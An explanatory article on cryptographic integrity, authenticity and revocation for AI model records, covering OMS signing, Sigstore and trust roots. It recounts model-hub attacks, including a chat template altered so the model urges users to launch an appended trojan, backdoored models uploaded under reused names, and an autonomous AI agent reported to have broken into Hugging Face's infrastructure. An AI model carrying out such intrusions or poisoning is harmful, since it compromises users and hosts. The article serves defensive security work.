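# Root-of-trust designs for AI model records: integrity, authenticity and revocation

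## What is a model record, and what does its user need to check?

A model record is a statement about one specific version of an AI model. People rely on it when they decide whether to use that version. Examples include a list of the model's files with a fingerprint of each, and a page on which the makers describe how they trained and tested the model. People need these records because most people who run an openly available model did not make it. They download it from a model hub, a service that hosts and distributes model files, of which Hugging Face is the best known. The download is a folder, often many gigabytes of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them where they came from or how the model will behave.

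The publisher is the person or organisation that releases a model and signs its record. A registry stores records and vouches for their validity, and may or may not host the model files. The verifier is the person or, more often, the program that checks a record before using the model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), uses the terms producer, distributor and consumer for roughly the publisher, the hub and the verifier. A consumer who adapts a model and passes it on also becomes a producer, with its own claims to make.

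### The main forms of record

The most familiar model record is the model card, a document in which the publisher describes a model's intended uses, test results and risks. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, observe that cards are often vaguer about training data and hardware, and that readers must take the whole card on trust because nothing prevents the publisher from lying in it. Even when a card is honest, no mechanism ties it to the model's files, so anyone can copy it and put it beside different files.

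An AI bill of materials is an inventory of an AI system's components. The idea comes from conventional software, where such a list gives each component, its origin and its known vulnerabilities. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) trace the formal version to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration in 2018. For an AI system, the list also has to cover training datasets, training code, configuration and the weights, which are the numbers the model learned. Two software formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have extensions for this. Safronov and colleagues argue that neither links the components to their descriptions cryptographically, and they propose a scheme, also called TAIBOM, in which every component carries a signature. They slightly overstate the contrast, because they grant elsewhere in the paper that both formats can hold file checksums. However,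 a checksum alone doesn't identify who created it, which is an important limitation.

A signed manifest is a narrower record that lists the model's files with the digest of each (a short fingerprint, explained below). The publisher signs the list as a whole. CoSAI recommends one signature over the entire collection because a model consists of weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into units, and these pieces could become mismatched if they were signed separately. A bare manifest identifies exactly which bytes the publisher released but contains no claim about the model's quality.

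A registry entry is another kind of model record. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep a database of the most capable models. Developers would have to register a model before deploying it publicly, then confirm or update its entry twice a year. The entry would include the developer, the model's size, the computing power used to train it, the amount, type and provenance of its training data, any evaluation results and the security standards that protect it. Companies using these models would have to check that the developer had registered them. The proposal's summary does not list a digest of the model's files among the fields. A hospital could use an entry with only the listed fields to confirm that a developer had registered a model of a certain name and size, but not to check whether the files on its own server were that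 model.

Publishers can combine these forms. CoSAI suggests, for instance, adding the model card to the signed manifest as another field. The card's claims then take the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". Signing doesn't make a claim true, but it lets the reader hold A responsible for it and give less weight to A's future claims if it proves false.

### Integrity, authenticity and revocation status

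A user who has a model and its record needs to check three separate things. The integrity check shows whether the record and the files have changed since they were issued. The authenticity check shows who issued them. The revocation check shows whether the issuer still stands behind them.

Integrity, authenticity and revocation status are easy to confuse, and passing one check is weak evidence about the others. An attacker's malicious model can pass the integrity check because its files exactly match the attacker's own record. A model from the genuine publisher fails that check if the download stops halfway. A model can also pass both the integrity and authenticity checks after its publisher has withdrawn it.

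CoSAI lists three guarantees of signing: authenticity, integrity and provenance, which means that a user can trace how the model was made. Provenance is best treated as part of what a record claims, and the user checks it by checking the record. CoSAI understandably leaves out revocation status, because it can't be checked in the same way. A verifier can check integrity and authenticity offline, using the files, the record and a key, and the same check will give the same result in ten years. But the publisher can stop endorsing the model at any time, and the verifier can learn this only from an outside source.

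### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function computes a short, fixed-length output, called a digest, from a file of any size. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same input always gives the same digest, but even the smallest change to the input gives an unrelated one. For example, the SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The computation involves no secret, so anyone can repeat it.

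A digest is useful only if two attacks are infeasible. The first is finding a different file with the same digest as a given file, which takes about $2^{256}$ attempts for a sound 256-bit function. The second is finding any two files that share a digest, which takes only about $2^{128}$ attempts because the attacker can match each file tried against every other. The second attack matters when the publisher is the attacker, because a publisher who could construct such a pair could submit the harmless file for testing and ship the harmful one. There is no mathematical proof that SHA-256 resists either attack, but cryptographers rely on it because years of public attempts have not broken it. An older function, SHA-1, was broken in 2017, when researchers published two different PDF files with the same digest.

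A digest covers every byte of a file, including bytes that the model software never reads. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), an article on the technology site iXBT, describes an attack that used such bytes. A security researcher scanned 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. In the campaign he examined most closely, the attackers appended a Windows program to a model file, after the weights, where the software that runs the model ignores it. They also changed the template that turns a conversation into model input, so that each reply opened with a command to extract and launch the program. The model otherwise chatted normally, and trying it out would not have revealed the appended program, but the file's digest would have differed from the original's.

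Only a user who had the original's digest would have seen a mismatch. If the attackers had published a digest of their own file, it would have matched. The expected digest therefore has to come from someone the user has reason to trust, and digital signatures exist for this purpose.

To sign, a publisher first generates a private key $sk$, which it keeps secret, and a public key $pk$, which anyone may have. For a message $m$, the publisher computes a signature $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m)$. Anyone can then run $\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma)$, which returns accept or reject. If $m$ is a manifest, a signature over a few kilobytes covers all the gigabytes whose digests the manifest lists. The scheme is secure if nobody without $sk$ can produce an acceptable signature on a new message, even after seeing many genuine signatures. This security depends on a mathematical problem being hard. In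 one common family of schemes, the problem is to recover $x$ from $g$ and $g^x$ in a suitably chosen group. Security also depends on only the publisher being able to use the private key, which mathematics cannot ensure.

A public key doesn't identify its owner, so a valid signature shows only that someone holding the matching private key made it. To connect the key with a name, the verifier needs a certificate, which is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named identity. Certificates usually have an expiry date. The verifier checks the certificate with the authority's public key, then checks the record with the publisher's public key, which the certificate contains. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software that Meiklejohn and colleagues have adapted to models, uses such certificates. Its authority binds a newly generated key to an online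 account that the developer has shown they control.

### Two meanings of "root of trust"

The verifier now needs the authority's public key and a reason to trust it. Another authority may have certified that key, but then the verifier needs a reason to trust the second authority's key too. The chain has to end in something that the verifier trusts without further proof and from which all the other trust derives. This is the root of trust, a phrase engineers use in two senses.

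In the hardware literature, a root of trust is a component, such as a small piece of start-up code in memory that nobody can rewrite, together with a key or digest fixed at the factory. When the machine starts, this code checks the next program before handing over control. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. If the first component is sound, each later one has passed a check by the component before it. Trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas of a processor that can prove which code they are running, start from a root of this kind.

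In the literature on signatures, a root of trust is a key, or the institution that controls the key. A web browser, for example, comes with a list of certificate authorities that its maker has decided to accept, and every padlock in the address bar depends on a certificate that traces back to one of them. For model records, this sense comes up first, because a hospital has to decide whose signature it accepts before it matters which chip the model runs on. A hardware root of trust also relies on an institution's key. When a chip proves to a distant user what code it is running, the user checks the proof against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, so the proof is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer's key.

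No higher authority can catch a root's mistakes. In 2011 attackers broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and issued certificates that let them impersonate other people's websites. Meiklejohn and colleagues recount that the response was Certificate Transparency, a system of public append-only logs where site owners can find certificates that should not exist. The system protects web certificates and is only a precedent for models.

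### Documented failures on model hubs

In the following cases, the users either had nothing to check or did not check what they had, so the attackers succeeded without breaking a hash function or forging a signature.

Attackers have long used misleading names to deceive users. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* described Hugging Face accounts whose names imitated known organisations, a practice also seen on software package sites. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reported a case from May 2026 in which a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated openai/privacy-filter, a model for detecting personal data that OpenAI had released the month before. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), an analysis by the security firm HiddenLayer, found that the attackers had copied OpenAI's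 model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real document. The only significant change was an instruction to run a script, which on Windows installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. The download count therefore doesn't show how many victims there were, and popularity is weak evidence of authenticity. The function that fetched the malware was named "verify checksum integrity". An integrity check is useful only if the verifier's own software performs it, against a value from a source the attacker does not control.

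Requiring a signature would not alone have protected these users either. The attackers could have signed their repository as Open-OSS, and the signature would have been valid. The authenticity check works if the verifier already knows that the signer should be OpenAI.

Even a model's exact name can lead a user to the wrong model. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the name again and upload a different model at the old address. If the publisher had first transferred its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirected requests for the old address there, so users noticed nothing. Once someone uploaded a different model at the old address, users received that model instead. The researchers registered abandoned names still listed in Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues, uploaded models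 containing a backdoor, and gained access to the machines on which each company's service deployed them. Google has since begun scanning daily for orphaned models.

A model's name is also unreliable when an outsider gets into the publisher's real account. In November 2023 the security firm Lasso searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face for access tokens, the strings of characters that let a program act on behalf of a user. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) reports that 1,681 of the tokens it found still worked. They gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft. Of these tokens, 655 had write permission, including 77 that could write to an organisation's account. To show that the access worked, Lasso created an empty test repository inside Meta's official account for its Llama models. Many of the organisations revoked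 their tokens on the day Lasso told them.

That response is not guaranteed. Tenable's *LLaVA-NeXT HuggingFace Token Disclosure* (2025) reported a privileged token in the public code of LLaVA-NeXT, an open project for models that handle images and text. After writing to the maintainers five times over seven weeks without getting a fix, Tenable published advice to treat every model from three Hugging Face organisations as untrusted. This was in effect a revocation, but it was issued by an outsider on a web page, where no verifier's software would have detected it. The advice covered every model because users could not tell which files, if any, an intruder had changed. Signatures made with a key kept away from the hub would have helped, because an intruder with only the upload token could not have signed altered files.

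Finally, the hub itself can be compromised. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure and obtained several internal credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but users without a publisher's signature to check had only the hub's word for it. CoSAI claims that model signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model. This is true only for users who verify the signature and who got the publisher's key or identity from somewhere other than the distributor.

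Few users could check a publisher's signature on a model. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their uploads with their own keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite two measurements, from 2023 and 2024, in which fewer than 2% of the models on the hub used the feature. The Python Package Index, the main source of Python software, dropped a similar option in 2023 after few publishers had used it and a significant share of the signatures could not be verified.

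### An invented example

In this invented example, a laboratory publishes a model as three files: the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer. It signs a manifest of the files through an online signing account. A hospital uses the model throughout the period the example covers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 May | The laboratory signs version 1.0 |
| 9 June | An attacker takes over the laboratory's signing account |
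| 12 June | The attacker signs a tampered version 1.1 |
| 20 June | The laboratory discovers the takeover |

Suppose the hospital's software runs all the checks on version 1.1 on 15 June. Version 1.1 passes every one, as version 1.0 does. The digests of the three files match those in the manifest, because the attacker computed the manifest's digests from the tampered files. The signature is valid, and the certificate has the laboratory's name on it. The laboratory has not issued a revocation, because nobody there yet knows there is anything to revoke.

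From 20 June, revocation is the only one of the three checks that can distinguish the versions, and only if the laboratory words the revocation well. If the laboratory withdraws everything the account ever signed, it also withdraws version 1.0, which is sound and which the hospital has relied on since May. If it only shuts the attacker out of the account, the signature on version 1.1 stays valid. The hospital also has to hear about the revocation, because it may have installed version 1.1 on 15 June, five days before the laboratory knew of the attack.

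## How does a signature tie a record to a model's files?

In the invented example, the hospital's software checked three files against a manifest the laboratory had signed. That check works only if the hospital computes the digests the same way the laboratory did, so both need to follow the same format.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is the best-developed format for a signature that ties a record to a model's files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for open-source software security, produced it with engineers from Google, NVIDIA, HiddenLayer and other companies. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that an OMS signature is a separate file stored beside the model, so the publisher does not have to alter or repackage anything. CoSAI prefers a separate file to a signature inside the model file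 because each of the many model formats would need its own extension.

### From a folder of files to a signed bundle

The signing program first computes a digest of every file in the model's folder. The library that Meiklejohn and colleagues released can use either SHA-256 or BLAKE2 as the hash function. The program then records each file's path and digest as a pair in the manifest. The paths matter because swapping the names of two files would change these pairs but not the set of digests.

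There are many ways to write down the same list, and a different order or an extra space would give the list a different digest. The program therefore puts the manifest in canonical form, which means one fixed way of writing it, with the files in alphabetical order of their full paths. It can then also compute a root digest for the whole model. For three files with digests $d_1, d_2, d_3$, a natural choice is

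$$r = H(d_1 \,\|\, d_2 \,\|\, d_3),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the values end to end. CoSAI recommends the root digest because other documents about the model can then refer to it by a single value.

Next, the program writes the manifest as an in-toto statement. In-toto is a framework for signed claims about software. Under its *Statement layer specification*, each statement has a subject (the names and digests of the files it applies to), a predicate (the claim) and a predicate type (the kind of claim). Descriptions of OMS differ on where the file list goes. In the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, a release of the reference software, the subject contains each file's path and digest. In *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, a tutorial by the developer hsiangjenli, the verifier finds them in the predicate and also checks a single digest for the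 whole model. The difference matters to anyone writing a compatible tool, but it doesn't affect security because the signature covers the entire statement.

The program signs the statement in a DSSE envelope (the letters stand for Dead Simple Signing Envelope). The envelope contains the exact bytes of the statement, $b$, a label for their type, $t$, and the signature. Apart from a fixed prefix, the signature is

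$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk,\; |t| \,\|\, t \,\|\, |b| \,\|\, b),$$

where $|t|$ and $|b|$ are lengths. Including the type stops an attacker from taking something the publisher signed for another purpose and presenting it as a model statement. Keeping the exact bytes lets the verifier check the signature before it tries to interpret the text, so a malformed statement from a stranger never reaches the code that reads statements. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* mentions a humbler benefit, which is that the manifest and the signature are in one file instead of two. *Software attestations*, from the build-security framework SLSA, recommends the same combination of DSSE and in-toto for software in general.

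Finally, the program stores the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, a JSON file that also holds the material needed to check the signature. If the publisher signs through Sigstore, that material includes a short-lived certificate and proof that a public log recorded the signing. Publishers can instead use a company's own certificates, a self-signed certificate or a key pair without a certificate. OpenSSF keeps the hashing scheme and signature format the same in every case.

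To verify a model, a program works through these layers in reverse. It opens the bundle, checks the signature on the envelope and extracts the expected digests. It then hashes the files on disk by the same method and compares each result with the manifest. CoSAI counts the signature as valid only if everything matches. It also tells verifiers to start by checking the signer's identity against their organisation's policy. The OMS software makes this check hard to skip for Sigstore signatures because the user has to enter the expected identity in the command.

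### Changing one file

Suppose the three files of version 1.0 have the digests below, which are invented and shortened. An attacker who controls the download server then changes one number in the configuration file, the ID of the token at which the model should stop writing.

| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 7c1e… | e09a… |
| model.safetensors (the weights) | 41b8… | 41b8… |
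| tokenizer.json | d35f… | d35f… |

The hospital's program finds that the signature is valid, because nobody has changed the manifest. The weights and the tokenizer match the manifest, but the configuration file does not, so the program rejects the model.

The attacker might respond by replacing 7c1e… with e09a… in the manifest. All three files then match the manifest, but the signature fails because the laboratory signed different bytes. If the attacker signs the edited manifest with their own key, the signature is valid, but the hospital doesn't accept the signer's identity. The attacker's remaining option is to sign as the laboratory, as the attacker in the earlier example did after taking over the laboratory's account.

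Separate signatures on the three files would be weaker than one signature over the whole manifest. If the laboratory had signed each file separately for version 1.0 and for an older version 0.9, the attacker could combine the new weights with the old tokenizer, and every signature would be genuine. The tokenizer turns text into numbers, and the weights work properly only with the numbering they were trained on, so the combination could produce anything from gibberish to slightly wrong answers. An interrupted update could cause the same mixture without an attacker. With one signature over the manifest, the old tokenizer fails the check because its digest is not in the manifest for version 1.0.

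The manifest still contains a digest for each file so that, according to CoSAI, computers can hash many files at the same time and users can check just the files they need. Checking a subset is useful because hubs often store the same weights in several formats, and a given user loads only one.

An added file is a less obvious danger. A program that checks only the files listed in the manifest will miss an extra file in the folder, and the software that loads the model might use that file. A careful verifier therefore rejects folders with unlisted files, or loads only the listed ones. CoSAI suggests that hubs reject uploads containing unlisted files.

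### Hashing very large files

SHA-256 processes a file in order, and each step needs the result of the one before. A server with 128 processors can therefore use only one of them on a single file. Meiklejohn and colleagues get round this by cutting a large file into chunks $C_1, \dots, C_n$, of 1 GB each by default, and computing

$$H(H(C_1) \,\|\, H(C_2) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, H(C_n)).$$

The processors can compute the inner hashes in parallel. The outer hash then takes almost no computation, since each inner digest is only 32 bytes. A 2.5 GB file gives three chunks, so the outer hash processes just 96 bytes.

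This is as safe as the ordinary method. Suppose two different files, cut into chunks of the same size, had the same final digest. If their lists of chunk digests differ, the outer hash has given the same output for two different inputs. If the lists are the same, two different chunks must have the same digest. Either way, there is a collision in $H$.

The argument holds only if both files are hashed by the same procedure. For example, a file containing only the 96 bytes of chunk digests from the 2.5 GB file has an ordinary SHA-256 digest identical to the large file's chunked digest. The signed statement therefore has to record the hashing method as well as the digests, and in hsiangjenli's account the verifier uses that recorded information to recompute the hashes.

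Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the chunked method on several large open models. The figures below come from the most powerful of their three machines, which had 128 virtual processors (AMD EPYC 7B13, 2.45 GHz) and 240 GB of memory. The last column is size divided by hashing time.

| Model | Size (GB) | Hashing (s) | Hashing and signing (s) | Hashing speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14.03 | 0.88 | 1.36 | 15.9 |
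| gemma-7b | 47.74 | 1.73 | 2.23 | 27.6 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 261.93 | 157.26 | 157.97 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,275.95 | 1,940.62 | 1,941.23 | 1.2 |

Signing adds about half a second for most of the models, mainly because the program has to contact Sigstore's log. Verifying a signature happens offline, so it adds only about 6 milliseconds to the hashing, which takes up nearly all of the verification time.

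The speeds in the last column vary so much because Linux keeps recently used files in memory, and only the smaller models fitted into the machine's 240 GB. This is why Mixtral-8x22B took 91 times as long as gemma-7b, although it is only about five and a half times the size. The 0.88 seconds for gemma-2b is therefore partly a measurement of memory speed. A server that had to read the same 14 GB from a disk as fast as the one in the last two rows would need around 10 seconds, which is still short but a fairer number to plan with. Hashing a single 1 TB file took 800 seconds on this machine, and saving it took 4,151 seconds.

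The time verification adds also depends on when the hashing happens. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, studied KServe, an open-source platform that runs models on clusters of machines. Each new copy of a model has to fetch its weights before it can respond, which took 40.7 minutes for a 140 GB model from ordinary cloud storage. Hashing the bytes as they arrived increased delivery time by less than 0.1%, while hashing them in a second read after the download increased it by up to 53%.

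### Checking models on the graphics processor

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), but existing tools check their digests on the CPU. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (October 2025), Spoczynski and Melara proposed moving the hashing to the GPU. They claim this cuts the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds.

How much time a GPU saves in hashing a model probably depends on where the weights are. At the slowest rate Meiklejohn and colleagues measured, hashing 100 GB on ordinary processors would take about 85 seconds. They identify the disk as the main bottleneck for large files, and a GPU can't hash bytes until the disk has delivered them. The gain should be larger when the weights are already in fast memory, or when a server loads them directly onto the GPU and would otherwise have to send them through the main processor.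 Gan and Ghodsi's *Sentry* (2025), an earlier GPU system, reached speedups of up to 269 times, but this figure is for the time-critical phase of authenticating a model, not for its total startup time.

Spoczynski and Melara also give a security reason for the change, which may be the better one. If the main processor checks a file and then copies it to the GPU, an attacker with access to the machine can alter the weights between the check and their use. Hashing the weights where they will run narrows that gap. However, a distant user would still need proof that the GPU performed the check. Spoczynski and Melara's comparison lists this hardware attestation as unavailable until a future Intel technology extends a trusted execution environment to the GPU.

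### When to sign and when to check

A signature protects a model only after it is signed. If a publisher signs just before release, an insider could have altered the weights at any time since training ended, and the signature would cover the altered version. CoSAI therefore advises signing as early as possible and again at publication. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the signing software, proposes that the training system sign the model when saving it, under either its own identity or the developer's.

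CoSAI recommends that users check the signature right after downloading a model and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. Hubs can also check signatures and show the result on the model's page. This is convenient, but a user who relies on the hub's check still has to trust the hub.

Kliukovkin found a practical obstacle to automatic checks in KServe. When an operator packages a model as a container image, the standard way to ship server software, the cluster can check the image's digest before starting anything. But most models are loose files in cloud storage, and KServe downloads them after those checks finish. He has proposed that the component that downloads the files also verify them and refuse to start a model that fails. It would check the files only once, so another program sharing the same storage could still alter them afterwards.

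### Cryptographic assumptions

A verifier with the right public key and working software can accept a tampered model in only two ways. The first is that the publisher never signed the statement, and the attacker either forged a signature or used the publisher's key. The second is that the statement is genuine, but at least one changed file has the same digest as the original.

An outsider who wants to replace a file in this way has to match that particular file's digest. The difficulty of doing this is called second-preimage resistance. Matching any one of $T$ published digests is easier, but still impractical. With a trillion targets, about $2^{40}$, the expected work for a 256-bit function falls from $2^{256}$ attempts to $2^{216}$.

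Protection against a dishonest publisher, who can choose both files in advance, requires the stronger property of collision resistance, which means that nobody can find any two files that share a digest. The unread bytes in model files would make a collision easy to exploit, because the publisher could vary them freely while searching. A collision would let one signed statement cover both files. Without a collision, a publisher can still sign two different versions, but this takes two statements, and anyone who obtains both can prove that the publisher signed both versions.

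The signature scheme must be unforgeable. Sigstore's default is ECDSA on a standard curve called P-256, and its security rests on a version of the discrete logarithm problem described earlier. It also depends on good random numbers, an assumption that's easy to overlook. To sign a message with digest $z$, the signer picks a fresh secret number $k$, derives a value $r$ from it, and computes

$$s = k^{-1}(z + r\,x) \bmod q,$$

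where $x$ is the private key and $q$ is a fixed prime. The signature is the pair $(r, s)$. If the signer ever uses the same $k$ for two messages, anyone who sees both signatures can compute $k = (z_1 - z_2)/(s_1 - s_2)$ and then $x = (s_1 k - z_1)/r$, with all arithmetic modulo $q$. A faulty random number generator can thus hand over the private key while the mathematics of the scheme remains unbroken.

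A large quantum computer would break these signatures but weaken the hashes much less. Shor's algorithm solves the discrete logarithm problem efficiently, so anyone with such a computer could derive a private key from the public one. The best known quantum attack on second-preimage resistance, Grover's algorithm, still needs about $2^{128}$ steps against SHA-256. Spoczynski and Melara expect long-term security to require quantum-resistant hash functions, but the signatures are the more urgent problem.

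Future quantum computers could threaten signed records that people still check years later. A hospital might run the same model for a decade, or a court in the 2040s might need to know what a laboratory released in 2026. By then, a forger with a quantum computer could produce a manifest with a valid signature and a false date for files the laboratory never released. The court would need independent evidence of what existed in 2026, and that evidence couldn't rely on an old signature.

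Publishers can prepare for quantum attacks by adding a second signature from a quantum-resistant scheme. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first standards for such schemes in August 2024. Signatures under one of them, ML-DSA, are at least 2,420 bytes long, compared with 64 for ECDSA on P-256. The extra size is inconvenient for websites that send signatures with every connection, but negligible for a model with 14 GB of weights. The publisher can sign the existing manifest again without rehashing the model.

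### Files that the signature leaves out

A model's behaviour depends on its template and configuration as well as its weights. The template determines the exact text the model receives, and it can add instructions that the user never sees. The configuration affects how the software runs the model and when a reply ends. Both are small text files that people often edit by hand. Signing only the weights leaves these files easy to edit, but anyone who can edit them can then change how the model behaves without changing the digest of the weights.

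Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, found that signing weights without the templates and configuration leaves users exposed to altered behaviour, and that signing the full set of files closes this gap. For the same reason, users who check only the files they need, as CoSAI suggests they may, have to include the template and configuration as well as the weights in the preferred format.

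Some of the relevant files do not exist when the publisher signs. If a hospital adds its own instructions or a program that reformats the model's answers, it has to protect those itself, for instance with its own signed manifest. Many people also run a quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. A signature on the original weights doesn't cover that copy, as Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*.

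### Adoption

The figure of fewer than 2% for Hugging Face dates from 2023 and 2024 and concerns the hub's older GPG signing feature, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Meiklejohn and colleagues contrast that feature with Maven Central, the main source of Java packages, which requires a signature on every package. This suggests that adoption has been low elsewhere more because signing is optional and awkward than because of any technical limit, although requiring signatures doesn't make users check them.

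NVIDIA is the clearest example of adoption at scale. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025. The catalogue displays a badge on signed models, and users can check the signatures with the open-source tool. One of the signed models is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. A valid signature on that model confirms that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but users would need a signature from Meta to check whether they match Meta's release.

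NVIDIA's instructions tell users to download the model, its signature and the certificate used to check the signature from the same NGC service. An attacker who controlled that service could replace all three, and a first-time user would still see a successful verification. A user who had saved the certificate earlier or obtained it elsewhere would notice the replacement. The instructions are more careful about the verification software, and recommend checking its digest before installing it.

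No newer percentage seems to be public for other publishers and hubs. When Sigstore announced version 1.0, it described the software as ready to integrate with hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle, and hoped that training frameworks would eventually sign models automatically when developers saved them. Red Hat ships a tool that can verify OMS signatures before a model starts on a cluster, but an operator has to select which models it checks. In July 2026, Kliukovkin wrote that enforcing signatures when platforms download models was still manual, and his own proposal for KServe was then under review.

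## Why should anyone trust the key that signed?

A valid signature shows that someone used a particular private key. Before the hospital accepts version 1.0 of the laboratory's model, it also needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to the laboratory and a rule that authorizes the laboratory to sign the model. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a signature made under an email address shows only that the signer had logged in to that account at the recorded time. The signer could be someone who stole the password or an employee without permission to release models.

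### Identity policies

An identity policy sets out who may sign which model. The hospital's policy might accept a model named "triage" only from the laboratory's release account, and only with Google as the login provider. The policy needs to specify the provider because another one might let people register email addresses without checking them, and a stranger could then claim the laboratory's address there and sign under it. Sigstore advises verifiers to decide which providers they accept, and to find out how those providers check identities and deal with stolen accounts.

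A policy can also be too loose. Petrov's *Sigstore in an Isolated Environment* describes signing container images inside a company, and its example policy accepts every identity at the company's own code-hosting service. That is reasonable if everyone with an account there is a colleague, but an equivalent policy on a public service such as GitHub would accept anyone with an account.

The hospital can copy the right identity from a contract or from the laboratory's own website. It can't safely copy the identity from the download page, because an impostor may have written that page, as in the Open-OSS case. For conventional software, Sigstore points to a proposal, TAP-18, under which a repository could list in signed metadata the identities that may sign its packages. A model hub could do the same, but its users would then depend on the hub for the signer's identity, which is the most important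 line in their policy.

### Pinning the publisher's key

Pinning is the simplest way to connect a key with a publisher. The verifier stores the publisher's public key, or its digest, and accepts only signatures that match it. No outside institution takes part, so the publisher is the root of trust.

An attacker then has to steal the publisher's private key, or replace the public key before the verifier stores it. The hospital can make replacement difficult, for example by getting the key's digest in a signed contract.

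Pinning limits the damage from a theft to one publisher, but it assumes that the publisher can keep a key both secret and available for years. If the laboratory loses the key, it can't sign version 2.0, and every user has to obtain a new key through some trustworthy channel. If a thief copies the key, nobody may notice, because the thief can sign a tampered model and show it to a single victim without the laboratory ever seeing the forgery. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention Sigsum, a system that addresses this by having publishers manage their own keys but record every signature in a public log.

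An expiry date limits how long a stolen key is useful if the verifier's software enforces it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026) describes a flaw in sigstore-go, Sigstore's Go library. Before version 1.2.1, the library did not compare the signing time with the validity period of a publisher's self-managed key, so it accepted signatures made after the key had expired. The US cybersecurity agency's July 2026 assessment lists no exploitation of the flaw.

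### The publisher as root in the verifiable-credentials design

*Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2021) also makes the publisher the root of trust. Its research system uses verifiable credentials, a format for signed claims that third parties can check. A program acting for the publisher signs a model's bill of materials and passes it to a second program that represents the model. The publisher's program can then shut down. The model's program stays online and answers queries from a third program, which acts for the person using the model and displays the results on a web page.

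The user's program still has to find the publisher's key. Barclay and colleagues describe one method, did:web, in which an organisation posts its public key in a file at a fixed place on its own website. A hospital that knows a university's web address can then find the key without having stored it beforehand. However, the hospital now relies on the certificate authority that vouches for the website, and on everyone who can upload files to it. Barclay and colleagues assume that only authorised people can do so. An intruder who replaced the key file could sign as the university, and did:web has no public log where the university might spot the change.

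The system also assumes that the user trusts the publisher to describe the model accurately. A hospital, for example, can't use cryptography to determine which publishers deserve that trust. An unknown publisher could obtain a credential from a better-known body, but the user would then need a reason to trust that body. Barclay and colleagues call this a governance challenge and suggest that it needs some kind of registry of trustworthy issuers.

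### Certificate authorities and long-lived keys

A hospital that uses models from 50 publishers would have to pin 50 keys and keep them all up to date. With a certificate authority, it stores only the authority's key. The authority checks each publisher's identity and issues a certificate, typically valid for years, and the publisher attaches the certificate to its signatures.

The authority gives the attacker a second target. An attacker who breaks into it can forge signatures in anyone's name, whereas a publisher's stolen private key allows forgeries only in that publisher's name. If a verifier accepts several authorities, the attacker can choose the weakest. The DigiNotar breach shows that this is a realistic worry. A company's private authority for signing models need not record its certificates in public logs as web authorities do. If it doesn't, the first sign of a false certificate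 may be a tampered model already in use.

Cost is another obstacle. Sigstore's *A New Kind of Trust Root* explains that developers can't directly use web certificates to sign software, and that the commercial alternatives are expensive and awkward for open-source projects with no legal identity. Many people who publish models on hubs have the same problem, though a company like NVIDIA does not.

Long-lived certificates also create work when they expire. According to Sigstore's *Security Model* for its certificate authority, Fulcio, publishers have to re-sign everything before the old certificate expires, and they sign with both the old and new certificates for long periods. There are exceptions, such as Windows, which accepts a program with an expired certificate if a trusted timestamp shows that the developer signed it while the certificate was valid. Sigstore uses the same idea with much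 shorter-lived certificates.

### Identity-based signing with Sigstore

Sigstore lets a publisher sign with an ordinary online account and no permanent key. When the laboratory's release manager signs version 1.0, the following happens:

1. **Login token.** The signing program sends her to a login provider, such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub. After she logs in, the provider returns a token, which is a short signed statement that she controls the account. The protocol for this is OpenID Connect (OIDC).
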